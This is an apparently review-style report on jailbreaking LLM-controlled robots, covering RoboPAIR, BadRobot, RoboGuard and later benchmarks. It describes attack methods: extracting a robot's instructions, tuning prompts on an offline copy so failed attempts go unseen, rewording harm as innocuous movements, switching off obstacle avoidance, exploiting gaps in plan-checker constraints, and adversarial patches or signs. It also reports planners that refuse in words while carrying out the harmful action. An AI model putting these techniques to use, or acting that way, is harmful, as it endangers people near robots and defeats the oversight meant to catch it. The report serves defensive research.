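A perfect score on 35 trials still leaves the true success rate uncertain. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 90% to 100%. But the five trials of each action are nearly repeats, and counting each of the seven actions as one trial would lower the bottom of the interval to 59%. The researchers also chose the actions, so they are not a random sample of what an attacker might want. The robots are still vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works for one action.

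The scores also measure different outcomes, from a written plan on Dolphins to a physical action on the Go2. Robey and colleagues first got the Go2 to disclose its standing instructions. They then ran PAIR and RoboPAIR offline to search for prompts, using OpenAI's models loaded with those instructions in place of the robot, and read the finished prompts to the Go2 through its phone app.

RoboPAIR adapted its prompts to a copy of the planner, and they then worked on the real one. The copy didn't have to be exact. Robey and colleagues believed that the Go2 used GPT-3.5 but could not be sure, so they also developed prompts against GPT-4, and those worked in all 35 trials too. An attacker who practises on a copy makes the failed attempts there, so a maker who watches the robot for repeated suspicious requests would not see them. The attacker still eventually needs access to the robot, which Robey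 and colleagues give as one reason they did not expect publication to lead to imminent catastrophe.

### How little of this needed adaptation

The fixed in-context attack did almost as well as RoboPAIR. The attacker first makes an openly harmful request, which the robot refuses, and then asks again with less detail about the situation. The refused request stays in the model's context, so the model has the information needed to recognise the second request as the same one. The model still complied in 101 of 105 trials across the three robots.

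RoboPAIR matched the in-context attack on Dolphins and succeeded in three more trials on the Jackal and one more on the Go2. All three extra successes on the Jackal were in covert surveillance, where the in-context attack worked in two of five trials and the fixed template in none. On Dolphins, RoboPAIR's first prompt usually worked, so it rarely needed the feedback loop. RoboPAIR far outperformed PAIR, which shows that adapting an attack to robots in general matters. The experiments provide much less evidence about the value of adapting to one robot's defence, because the defence was too weak for the difference to show.

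Robey and colleagues ask whether automated attacks are necessary, and conclude that robots of this kind are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". That seems a little strong, given that direct requests succeeded only nine times in 105. The planners usually refused when the user stated the harmful purpose, but they had no way to judge the movement when the request left the purpose out. Their makers could hardly train them to refuse the movements themselves, because a robot dog needs to walk forward for most of its ordinary tasks.

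### When the planner can switch off another layer

A jailbroken planner on the Go2 could call the function that turned off obstacle avoidance, which should have limited what the planner could do. Robey and colleagues exploited this with a fixed attack, separate from RoboPAIR, in which they chose the function calls themselves. With obstacle avoidance off, the robot would walk into whatever was in its path.

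Suppose that obstacle avoidance misses one obstacle in 100 and that a jailbreak always gets past the planner. If the two layers failed independently, the chance of a collision would be 1%. But if the jailbroken planner can turn obstacle avoidance off, the chance is close to 100%, and better obstacle sensors will not reduce it. The layers fail together because one controls the other, a different cause from the shared blind spots in the N-version experiments. Engineers could find this weakness before any attack by listing the functions available to the planner. Removing the function that turns off obstacle avoidance would restore it as a separate layer, although a jailbroken planner could still do harm that involves no collision.

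### The three weaknesses in BadRobot

Zhang and colleagues worked from a classification of how planners go wrong. They wrote 277 malicious requests for physical actions in seven categories: physical harm, privacy violations, pornography, fraud, illegal activity, hateful conduct and sabotage. They then designed one attack for each of three weaknesses.

The first weakness is that a jailbroken language model remains jailbroken when it plans actions. The attack places the malicious request in a context that fits the model's role as a robot, because ordinary chatbot jailbreaks conflict with that role and fail. The model then produces both a harmful reply and harmful actions.

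In the second, the model declines the request in its reply but still issues the commands. In the third, the planner fails to recognise harm. It may refuse an order that names the injury but accept a description of the movements that would cause it, because it does not work out the consequence. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to reword the requests for this attack. Neither the reworded request nor the planner's reply contains any sign of bad intent.

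They first tested the attacks on a planner they had built, running five different models. They counted an attack as successful if the planner produced the malicious actions.

| Model | Direct request | Jailbroken planner | Words and actions differ | Harm not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
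| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-Vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

Compliance rates differed widely between categories, so the averages depend on the mix of requests. GPT-4 Turbo carried out 79% of the direct requests for sabotage but only 3% of those for privacy violations. A benchmark with more sabotage requests would have given the same model a much higher average before any attack. GPT-4o, the newest of the three OpenAI models, complied far less often under the first attack than the other two did, but it still complied about half the time under each attack.

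Zhang and colleagues also ran simulated attacks on Code as Policies, ProgPrompt, VoxPoser and Visual Programming, four published frameworks, the last of which works on images rather than on a robot. In a test with ten malicious requests on Code as Policies, the attacks raised the success rate by an average of 60 percentage points over direct requests.

*BadRobot* (2025), whose final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested its attacks on two physical robot arms with GPT-4 Turbo as the planner. There were 35 attempts per attack, five from each category. The arms carried out the malicious command in 69% of attempts on average, compared with 23% for direct requests. These rates are slightly below those for the planner alone.

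### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The second weakness depends on the format of the planner's output. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the planner returns a structured message with one field for the spoken reply and another for the actions. When a user asked for something violent, the model sometimes put an apology in the first field and the requested movement in the second, so the robot apologised aloud while its arm carried out the movement. The attack adds wording that makes this mismatch more common.

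A check applied only to the verbal reply cannot stop this, however well it recognises harmful language. It correctly classifies the reply as a harmless refusal, but the harmful part of the message is outside the reply. Evaluators who score only the reply will likewise record a successful refusal for a trial in which the arm moved.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the split between the planner's reply and its actions partly to training, which has taught models to refuse in natural language far more than in code-like output. They tried a check that measures whether the reply and the actions agree in meaning. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the success rate of the mismatch attack from 36% to 21%, but that of the attack that relies on unrecognised harm only from 60% to 58%. The smaller reduction is expected because in the second attack the planner agrees to do something and then does it, so there is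 no disagreement to detect.

They also tested a version of the model with extra training on experience from a virtual environment, intended to improve its grasp of consequences. The rate for unrecognised harm fell to 49%, but the rate for the first attack rose from 40% to 46%, and the mismatch attack also became slightly more successful. These results are for one small model, but they suggest that fixing one weakness can make others worse.

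The mismatch that Zhang and colleagues found also appears in newer models. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested software agents, which act by calling tools such as databases, and counted the cases in which a model refused in text but made the forbidden call anyway. Under system prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made the forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 interactions in which it refused. Under prompts that stressed safety, the rate for Claude was 1%. A low rate isn't enough to show that an agent is safe, because a model that never refuses in text can make forbidden calls without producing a mismatch.

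*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared the same models in chat and tool-calling settings, using 2,304 prompts. Models made unsafe calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so the weaker signal doesn't fully explain those calls.

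Neither experiment involved a robot, but they suggest that the mismatch comes from how models handle actions in general, not just from one robot's message format.

### The 2024 attacks on newer systems

Attack rates from different years are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, separates four stages: the model accepts the malicious intent, the plan changes, the system generates executable actions, and physical harm follows. It recommends reporting planner compromise and physical consequences separately.

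Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, came closest to measuring the last stage for both 2024 attacks. They ran the attacks on 300 unsafe instructions in a household simulator and judged success mainly by whether the harmful outcome occurred. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, RoboPAIR succeeded in 50% of cases. The three BadRobot attacks succeeded in 55% (jailbroken planner), 48% (words and actions differ) and 32% (harm not recognised).

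RoboPAIR had scored 100% on the Jackal, whose planner was also GPT-4o, so a safer generation of models cannot explain the drop to 50%. Part of the drop is probably due to the agent's limited ability to carry out tasks. It completed only 65% of safe tasks, and an agent that often fails at safe tasks such as heating a cup of water will also often fail at harmful ones such as starting a fire. A better planner could therefore raise the harm rate even if it refused harmful requests just as often.

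The attack that relies on unrecognised harm was the least successful of the five in this simulator. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a newer model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, and found it the strongest of four attacks on every dataset. Its success rates ranged from 29% to 99%, against 17% to 81% for RoboPAIR, but accepting the request was enough to count as success. The planners and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, the results fit the trade-off between getting past a refusal and getting the harm done, since softer wording is easier to accept but may lose the detail that made the request dangerous.

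Some planners now resist attacks much better than others. In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a GPT model still rejected 85% of plans to harm humans after jailbreaking and carried out the harm in fewer than 1% of cases. Grok and Gemini were more likely to plan and complete harmful actions. Chepuri and Srivastava saw a similar contrast in attempts to change a robot's mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused many of these attempts by itself, while another planner let five of six attack categories through in every run.

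The rates have changed, but not in one direction. Planner refusal has become a useful layer in some models but remains close to worthless in others. None of these studies repeats the original seven actions on the original robots with a newer planner, so they can't show whether RoboPAIR's 100% success rate has fallen.

### Harmful actions without a jailbreak

A more basic problem is that a planner may do harm even when nobody has tried to deceive it. In experiments from late 2026, described in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a small robot arm and gave it three plainly worded household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. In 15 trials, the model never refused and always attempted the harmful action. It succeeded four times and failed the other 11 because the arm handled the objects badly.

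Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. While controlling the arm, it had mentioned the harm in only three of 464 calls, and most of its caution was about its own movements, such as not dragging the blade. The model could evidently recognise the danger, but in the control loop it had only to choose the next motion towards the goal, and its only other option was to give up on goals that could not be achieved.

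Unlike in BadRobot, where the refusal and the action appear in the same message, the model here refuses only when someone asks it about carrying out the instruction. The sample is small, and that question prompts a safety judgement in a way that the control loop does not. Grover did not test whether a safety reminder in the loop's instructions would have led the model to refuse there too. He also cites a larger test, RoboHarm, in which the same model refused two of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60.

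*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) likewise recorded no refusals from several models in the GPT-6 family when they controlled robots as coding agents. Attacks succeeded in 72% to 94% of cases. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort, which supports the suspicion that some of the earlier rates were lower because of incompetence. The explicitly harmful tasks included writing a prohibited slogan, so not all of the harms were physical injuries.

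Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, found something quite different for the same family of models. He gave six models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one task, the model had to put everything that needs cooling into a fridge, and one of the items was a *Salmonella* culture. The models always had access to information about the hazard. Each of the 11 tasks came in six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times.

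Across all six models, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. Nearly all of the increase came from the three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, stayed at or below 10% in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no clear trend.

Grover and Alt both ran GPT-6 Astra through the same control software, Inspect Robots, but Grover recorded no refusals in 15 trials, while Alt found at most 10% of episodes unsafe. The difference may come from the options each gave the model. Alt's robot could speak to the operator and could stop at any point, whereas Grover's could only move, report that it had finished or give up. Alt's model also chose whole skills, such as picking up and placing an object, while Grover's had to work out joint positions, which may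 have left it less attention for the consequences. Neither experiment varied these features separately. If the options matter, a refusal rate applies only to a model with a particular control loop, and a maker who changes the loop would have to measure the rate again.

In Alt's open-weight results, models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of all unsafe episodes. A monitor that blocked the action whenever the planner's output flagged a hazard might have prevented many of these episodes, although it would also stop some harmless work. But the share flagged was 90% when the model gave a single answer and only 55% when it controlled the robot step by step. In 32% of the unsafe step-by-step episodes, the model's visible output did not mention the hazard, so the monitor would have had nothing to detect.

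## Does a separate plan checker hold when the attack is tuned against it?

Jailbreaks work through wording, so a checker that never reads the attacker's words should be hard to jailbreak. RoboGuard's designers therefore do not give its language model the user's prompt. A malicious user who cannot change the map can then get past RoboGuard only by getting the planner to write a harmful plan that the checker's constraints happen to allow.

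### From a safety rule to a verdict on a plan

RoboGuard's language model works from its general rules, the current map, and a list of the robot's functions, such as goto(destination). For each rule in turn, the model reasons in writing about what the rule means for the places and objects on the map, then writes a constraint. RoboGuard joins the constraints with "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them.

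The constraints refer to the actions that are possible in the scene. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, the map has two regions and the robot can only navigate, so it has two possible actions, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). RoboGuard writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One of these operators, G, means "at every step from here on".

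Suppose a kitchen robot can also move objects and operate appliances, and its map contains a towel and a hob. The model might write this constraint:

G(puton(towel, hob) → G ¬switchon(hob))

In words, if the robot ever puts the towel on the hob, it must never switch the hob on afterwards.

A conventional program converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. This formula needs three states: "towel not yet on the hob", "towel on the hob" and "rule broken". The program then steps through the plan one action at a time and updates the state. If the plan is to pick up the towel, put it on the hob and switch the hob on, the last action leads to "rule broken", and RoboGuard rejects the plan. If a plan ends in either of the other states, RoboGuard lets it through unchanged.

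Now suppose the plan switches the hob on before putting the towel on it. The automaton ends in "towel on the hob", which the formula allows, so the plan passes and the towel catches fire. The program applied the formula correctly, but the formula covers only one of the two orders that create the hazard.

### What the guarantee covers

Ravichandran and colleagues' theorem guarantees that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the constraints. This helps against jailbreaks because an automaton enforces the constraints it is given, however the prompt is worded. But those constraints can be incomplete, as in the towel example.

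The guarantee also covers only behavior that the robot's functions can describe. If goto(ward) is the only function for a trip to the ward, a constraint can forbid the trip but cannot limit the robot's speed past the beds. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics matter for safety, and suggest that designers could use a different formal language in those cases.

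In one of their experiments, the attack success rate depended heavily on how the language model produced the constraints. They ran static RoboPAIR attacks on maps of an office building and changed only that step. In the normal setup, 4.3% of the attacks succeeded. When the model had to write constraints directly, without first reasoning step by step, the rate rose to 12.8%. When they also raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0 to 0.5, the rate reached 25.7%. With the reasoning left in, the higher temperature made no difference.

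The theorem held in all of these setups, including the one that let a quarter of the attacks through. Without the reasoning, the model left out some constraints and got others wrong, and the automaton enforced whatever constraints it received.

### The test against adaptive attacks

For their main evaluation, Ravichandran and colleagues used the seven harmful behaviours from the RoboPAIR experiments. They wrote ten phrasings of each and tried every phrasing on three kinds of map (a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area), for a total of 210 trials per attack. They also added and removed objects and regions at random. The figures below come from the version published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026.

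| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Static RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, black-box | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, grey-box, reads the map | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, grey-box, reads the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, white-box, reads both | – | 5.2% |

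No success rate is available for the adaptive attacks without RoboGuard, because the attacker developed them on the guarded robot. An attack that almost always worked on the planner alone rarely worked once RoboGuard checked the plans, and the white-box attacker still failed about 19 times in 20.

Ravichandran and colleagues summarise the results on their project page as a fall from 92% to under 3%, "even in adversarial settings". That is accurate for the static attacks and for an attacker who cannot read the constraints, but the figures are 3.8% and 5.2% for the attackers who can.

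The rise from 2.3% to 5.2% may be due to chance. In 210 trials, these rates correspond to about 5 and 11 successes. If 16 successes were divided at random between two equal groups, the split would be at least this uneven about one time in five. The 0.2% rate for direct requests would be less than half a success in 210 trials, so the published rates evidently average over more runs. Better evidence for a real effect is that the four adaptive rates rise steadily with the attacker's access, and that seeing the constraints helped more than seeing the map. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the increases as marginal but conclude that a strong adaptive attacker might still succeed.

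Ravichandran and colleagues also ran physical trials on a Jackal robot, which built its map as it drove. Static RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Thirty-five trials are too few to rule out a miss rate of a few percent. If the trials were independent, a checker that missed 2.3% of attacks would catch all 35 about 44% of the time, and one that missed 5.2% would do so about 15% of the time. They attribute the better physical result to easier scenes, since they could make the simulated ones harder. They ran no adaptive attacks on the physical robot.

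### What the adaptive attacker could do

Each adaptive attack made 15 queries to language models. RoboPAIR uses three models of its own in every round, so if the 15 queries include those to all three, the attacker may have tried only about five versions of each prompt.

One RoboGuard check takes a single query and about 4,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while developing one attack took between 20,000 and 53,000. Ravichandran and colleagues count this difference in RoboGuard's favour. But an attacker only has to develop a working prompt once, whereas every check uses more tokens. Even 53,000 tokens is not a large expense for anyone who seriously wants to misuse a robot. The 5.2% success rate therefore comes from an attack that took fairly few resources to develop.

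RoboPAIR is also poorly suited to attacking RoboGuard. It repeatedly rewrites the user's prompt until the planner produces something harmful that the robot can run, and it works mostly by persuading the planner. RoboGuard's language model never sees the prompt, so a more persuasive prompt has no effect on it. An attacker who can read RoboGuard's constraints may steer the planner towards an action that the constraints do not forbid, but RoboPAIR was not designed to search for such actions.

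More effort may not help the attacker much in a scene where the constraints have no gaps. The constraints depend on the rules and the map, and with the temperature at zero they should be nearly the same for a given scene whatever the user types. If they rule out every harmful plan, no prompt can get one through, even after thousands of tries. Even when there is a gap, the attacker still has to find it and get the planner to use it. The success rate therefore can't exceed the share of scenes that have a usable gap. Without knowing that share, it is unclear whether 5.2% reflects a weak search or nearly complete constraints.

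This limit holds only because the attacker could read the map but not alter it. An attacker who can rearrange the room or falsify the camera images can look for a scene in which the constraints are incomplete.

### A failure rate of 0.03% or 5.2%

RoboGuard's results give a concrete case of how multiplication can mislead. The unguarded planner complied with 1.25% of direct requests. Static RoboPAIR got past the planner 92.3% of the time and past both layers 2.3% of the time, so RoboGuard missed about 2.5% of the harmful plans that reached it. An engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would get

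0.0125 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. Under white-box attack the measured rate was 5.2%, more than 160 times higher.

Most of this gap comes from jailbreaking the planner rather than from tuning the attack against the checker. A static jailbreak raises the planner's failure rate from 1.25% to 92.3%, a factor of 74. Going from the static attack to the white-box one multiplies the joint rate by only about 2.3. The engineer's main mistake would be to count the planner's refusals as a working layer after testing them only on undisguised requests.

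The comparison is also not a clean test of whether the two layers fail independently. For any single set of inputs, it is always true that

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(checker misses, given that the planner failed)

and this needs no assumption of independence. The 0.03% is wrong because its two factors come from different inputs: direct requests for the planner and jailbreaks for the checker.

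For direct requests alone, however, the planner complied with 1.25% and 0.2% got past both layers, which implies that RoboGuard missed 16% of the resulting harmful plans. So 0.03% is too low by a factor of about six, even for the ordinary use it is meant to describe. One possible reason is that the planner accepts a plain harmful request mainly when the harm is hard to recognise, and a checker running on the same model may miss it too. This would be the positive covariance that Littlewood and Miller describe. But the 0.2% has a standard deviation just as large, so it may come down to one or two lucky attempts.

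The white-box trials cannot show whether the two layers' failures are dependent either, because the published figure combines the layers. If the planner complied almost every time, as it did under the static attack, then 5.2% is close to the checker's own miss rate, and the experiment mostly tested the checker alone. To test for dependence, researchers would have to record whether the planner complied on each attempt and whether the checker then approved the plan. They would also have to repeat the attacks with the two layers running on different models.

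### A second group's test of RoboGuard

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on the same 70 harmful requests, with RoboPAIR writing the final prompts. It compared RoboGuard with two other checkers and with the paper's own system, RuleGraph. In the adaptive version, the attacker received the map, the constraints with the reasoning behind them, and the verdict on every action in the plan. All the systems ran on GPT-4o.

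| Checker | Static attack, successes out of 70 | Adaptive white-box attack, successes out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A single model that judges the whole plan | 3 | 4 |
| SafePlan | 2 | 6 |
| RoboGuard | 4 | 7 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 0 |

RoboGuard's rates here, 5.7% and 10%, are roughly double those in the original study, but with so few successes the difference could be due to chance. Both studies found that the rate rises under adaptive attack. When Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer and smaller model, the static attack alone succeeded 7 times against RoboGuard.

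SafePlan had the largest increase. Unlike RoboGuard, it screens the user's instruction with a language model before planning. Taheri and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can see that model's reasoning can rephrase the instruction until it passes. The result is weak evidence for keeping the prompt away from the checker, because the difference is only four successes.

Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard resulted from a mistake in the constraints, which is consistent with the theorem. In one scene, the language model should have forbidden the robot to leave an oven on with its door open, but it wrote a constraint that forbade turning the oven *off*. In another, it forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not unplugging it, which also disables the detector.

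In the detector scene, the model also wrote a constraint requiring the robot to leave the detector on a closet shelf, as the attacker wanted. This is puzzling because a model that never sees the user's instruction should not know that the shelf is the destination. It may have picked the shelf from the map by chance, or Taheri and colleagues' setup may have let it see the instruction, in which case their results would understate what the original design can do.

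Taheri and colleagues also tested how the checkers handle instructions that mix harmless and harmful parts. Ravichandran and colleagues had found that RoboGuard never blocked a safe task, but they used only ten, which involved finding objects and inspecting ordinary areas. Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 longer instructions for a household robot, most of which combined legitimate chores with one hazard. The right response was to do the chores and leave out the hazard, or to refuse if nothing legitimate was left. RoboGuard did this in 16 cases. In 9, RoboGuard allowed the harmful part. In the other 72 there was no harm, but the robot refused the whole instruction or produced a wrong or incomplete plan.

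RuleGraph handled 81 of the 97 instructions correctly and let none of the 70 attacks through, though that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%. RuleGraph's designers wrote the instructions to expose the weakness it is meant to fix, so a test by somebody else would be more convincing.

RuleGraph also gives up some of RoboGuard's isolation. It writes its safety rules without access to the instruction, but uses the instruction to select the relevant ones and drops any rule that would make a legitimate part of the task impossible. If an attacker got a harmful part of the task classified as legitimate, the system might also drop the rule against it. That would be a common-cause failure, because one wrong judgement would weaken several checks. Taheri and colleagues' attacker found no prompt that did this, but it used the same kind of wording-based search as in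 the RoboGuard experiments. Taheri and colleagues do not claim that RuleGraph can prevent every attack.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An attack designed for plan checkers would focus more on the actions in the plan than on making the request persuasive. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated such an attack, called Blindfold, in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*. They found that a series of steps can do harm even when each one reads as harmless, and that language models often fail to foresee the result.

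The experiments tested three defences built for other language-model systems, with GPT-4o as the planner. Without these defences, 93.2% of the attacks got past the robot's existing safeguards.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | A separate model screens the input and output | 86.1% | 7.6% |
| SafeDecoding | Makes harmful words less likely as the planner writes | 88.7% | 4.8% |
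| VeriSafe | Checks the output formally against set safety rules | 76.5% | 17.9% |

These rates count all attacks that got past the defences, including some that then failed to produce the intended physical result. Llama Guard and SafeDecoding look for harmful language, so unsurprisingly they did little against attacks that used harmless language. VeriSafe, which checks actions against rules, did better but still let through about three quarters of the attacks.

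Huang and colleagues did not test RoboGuard, the closest of the three to VeriSafe. In principle, RoboGuard can stop a harmful combination of steps, because temporal logic can forbid one action from following another, as in the towel example. But its language model writes the constraints without access to the plan, so it has to identify the combination in advance. A robot with five functions and 50 objects has up to 250 possible actions and 62,500 ordered pairs of actions, and only a few of them are dangerous pairs. General rules narrow the search, but the model still has to identify each dangerous pair from the map alone.

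This is a drawback of the isolation that protects RoboGuard from jailbreaks. A checker that read the plan first could focus on the objects and actions in it, but the attacker influences the plan, so a language model that reads it may also read text the attacker chose. RuleGraph addresses a version of this problem by having a language model judge each plan without seeing the planner's explanation of why it is safe, so that a persuasive explanation can't get an unsafe plan approved.

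### RoboGuard in RoboJailBench

The least favourable results for RoboGuard come from RoboJailBench, a May 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues. It contains 590 images of robot and driving scenes, each with a harmful goal and a matching harmless one. The harms fall into 18 categories, from collisions and crushing to theft and unauthorised recording. Yeke and colleagues ran four attacks, RoboPAIR and the three from BadRobot, with and without RoboGuard. They saved the RoboPAIR prompts and reused them across defences, so these are static attacks, not tuned against RoboGuard.

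The benchmark counts an attack on the guarded system as successful only if the unguarded model accepted the same prompt. Comparing the two counts therefore gives the share of harmful requests that RoboGuard missed among those that reached it. Adding up the published results for all six datasets gives these totals:

| Attack | Accepted without RoboGuard | Still accepted with RoboGuard | Share missed |
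|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR | 332 | 212 | 64% |
| BadRobot, jailbroken planner | 129 | 114 | 88% |
| BadRobot, words and actions differ | 53 | 53 | 100% |
| BadRobot, harm not recognised | 444 | 444 | 100% |

In the original evaluation, RoboGuard missed about 2.5% of the harmful plans that static RoboPAIR got from the planner. In RoboJailBench, it missed 64% under an attack also called RoboPAIR. On this evidence, a checker's conditional miss rate varies between evaluations, so an engineer can't measure it once and use it as a fixed factor in a calculation.

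The attack that relies on harm going unrecognised is the most worrying for a plan checker. Its wording hides the harm much as Blindfold's steps do, and RoboGuard blocked none of the 444 prompts that the model had accepted.

Some of this may be due to how Yeke and colleagues had to adapt RoboGuard. The original robot built its map from sensors as it moved, but here a vision model had to write the map from a single picture. The team also added functions for picking up and placing objects, and fallbacks for formulas with syntax errors. If a fallback leaves out a broken constraint, RoboGuard lets through a plan that the constraint would have stopped.

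They also found that the translation from an instruction into the robot's functions sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently", so the plan RoboGuard checks shows no sign of the danger. But the robot may not carry out the dangerous part either, since a command to place a cup does not make it slam the cup down. The benchmark counts accepting such a plan as a successful attack, even if a real robot would have done nothing harmful.

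The results by category don't support blaming the remaining failures on RoboGuard's short list of rules, which don't cover theft, for example. In the scenes that Yeke and colleagues created themselves, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's successes on illegal activities from 13 of 15 to 1. On physical safety, which its rules address directly, it reduced them only from 25 of 30 to 11.

RoboGuard did no better overall than a much simpler defence, a paragraph reminding the model that it is observing the real world and that its answers have real consequences. Yeke and colleagues combined each defence's scores for blocking attacks and accepting harmless goals, and the two results differed by less than the margin of error. The reminder sometimes did better against the BadRobot attacks, while RoboGuard usually did better against RoboPAIR.

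In the benchmark, the system accepted all 590 harmless goals with RoboGuard, compared with 553 without it. RoboGuard can only block actions and cannot make the robot accept more goals, so the 590 probably counts only RoboGuard's verdicts and leaves out the model's own refusals. A checker with too few constraints would also accept every harmless goal, and across the four attacks RoboGuard let through 86% of the harmful requests that reached it.

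## Can an object in the scene mislead every layer that depends on the cameras?

The planner and the plan checker usually use the same world model, as they do in RoboGuard. An object that makes the perception system describe the scene wrongly can therefore mislead both layers at once, even if the reasoning of both is sound, so an attacker who changes the scene does not need a jailbreak.

### A person missing from the map

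Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets between an aisle, a packing room and a storeroom. One worker is standing in the packing room and another is crouching in the storeroom. The robot has a rule never to enter a room with a person in it. If perception finds both workers, the checker's language model turns the rule into this constraint, where ∧ means "and":

G ¬goto(packing_room) ∧ G ¬goto(storeroom)

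An operator wants a pallet in the storeroom, and the planner writes goto(aisle), goto(storeroom), lower(pallet). The checker rejects the plan at its second action.

Now suppose the vision model misses the crouching worker. The world model lists shelves and boxes in the storeroom, but no person. The checker's language model applies the rule to the only person on the map and writes:

G ¬goto(packing_room)

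The same plan never enters the packing room, so it satisfies the constraint and the checker approves it. Nothing in the request would trigger a refusal by the planner, because delivering a pallet to an empty storeroom is ordinary work. The robot then drives its load into a room where someone is crouching.

A more careful rule, such as staying two metres from every person, fails in the same way because it can only protect the people on the list. If the list is empty, every plan satisfies the rule.

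To see how much this matters, suppose that when the worker is on the map, the planner and the checker each overlook the danger 1% of the time, independently. Perception leaves the worker off the map with probability q, and then both layers always miss the danger. The chance that a harmful plan goes ahead is

q + (1 − q) × 0.01 × 0.01

If perception misses one person in a thousand, the overall failure rate is 0.11%, eleven times what the planner and checker would give with a perfect map. If an attacker can raise the miss rate q to 90%, the failure rate rises to about 90%. A flawless checker reading the same map would then lower it by only a thousandth of a percentage point, whether it replaced the existing checker or was added as a second one.

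A designer could let the robot enter only rooms that it has looked into and found empty. This helps when boxes block the camera's view of the worker, but not when the vision model fails to recognise a person in clear view. The low-level controller might still stop the robot if it has a laser rangefinder that the attack doesn't affect.

### Patterns, signs and shapes

The camera records an adversarial pattern accurately, but the vision model responds to it far too strongly and may misplace or overlook other things in the image. The pattern needn't mean anything to a human.

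An attack that uses a readable sign targets whichever model interprets the words. The vision model may read the sign perfectly, and the error comes later, when a language model treats the words as an instruction or as fact. Better vision does not prevent this error and may make the sign easier to read.

An object's shape affects both its outline in a camera image and the distances a laser measures to its surface, so one change in shape can disturb both. A flat printed pattern or a line of text has little effect on the laser's readings.

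Signs can contain orders or claims, and the notice in the hospital corridor contained both. Labels that record which text came from a camera can help a robot ignore such orders. False claims are harder to guard against, because a robot that ignored all written information would also ignore a wet-floor warning. In the warehouse, a false sign on the storeroom door could lead a model to record the room as empty before any camera has a view inside. Once the robot can see into the room, it should detect the worker despite the sign, so false claims are most dangerous when they are about places the robot can't yet see.

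A sign also has to be legible from the camera's position, and passers-by can read it too. But it doesn't depend on exact colours, and any model that can read is a possible target, so a sign probably needs less tailoring to one model than a pattern does. A simple detector that only draws boxes around people would not follow written orders.

The boundary between patterns and signs is blurry. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, developed a pattern that looks meaningless to a person but that a robot's model represents partly as if it were an action word.

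### What patches do to vision-language-action models

Most recent work on adversarial patches for robots targets vision-language-action models, which have neither a separate world model nor a written plan, so the patch affects the robot's movements directly. These attacks are usually tested on OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

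The studies differ mainly in what the attacker can see. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker only the encoders, which turn the image and the instruction into numbers. Lu and colleagues' attacker has full access to OpenVLA but none to the models it then attacks. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a grey-box attacker sees only the opening moments of a task and must finalize the patch before the rest of it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests attackers with full access and attackers who see only the robot's predicted actions. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses only the model's outputs, but puts the pattern on a small ball instead of a flat sheet.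 Its targets are π0, which differs from OpenVLA in architecture and training, and RDT, a model for two-armed robots.

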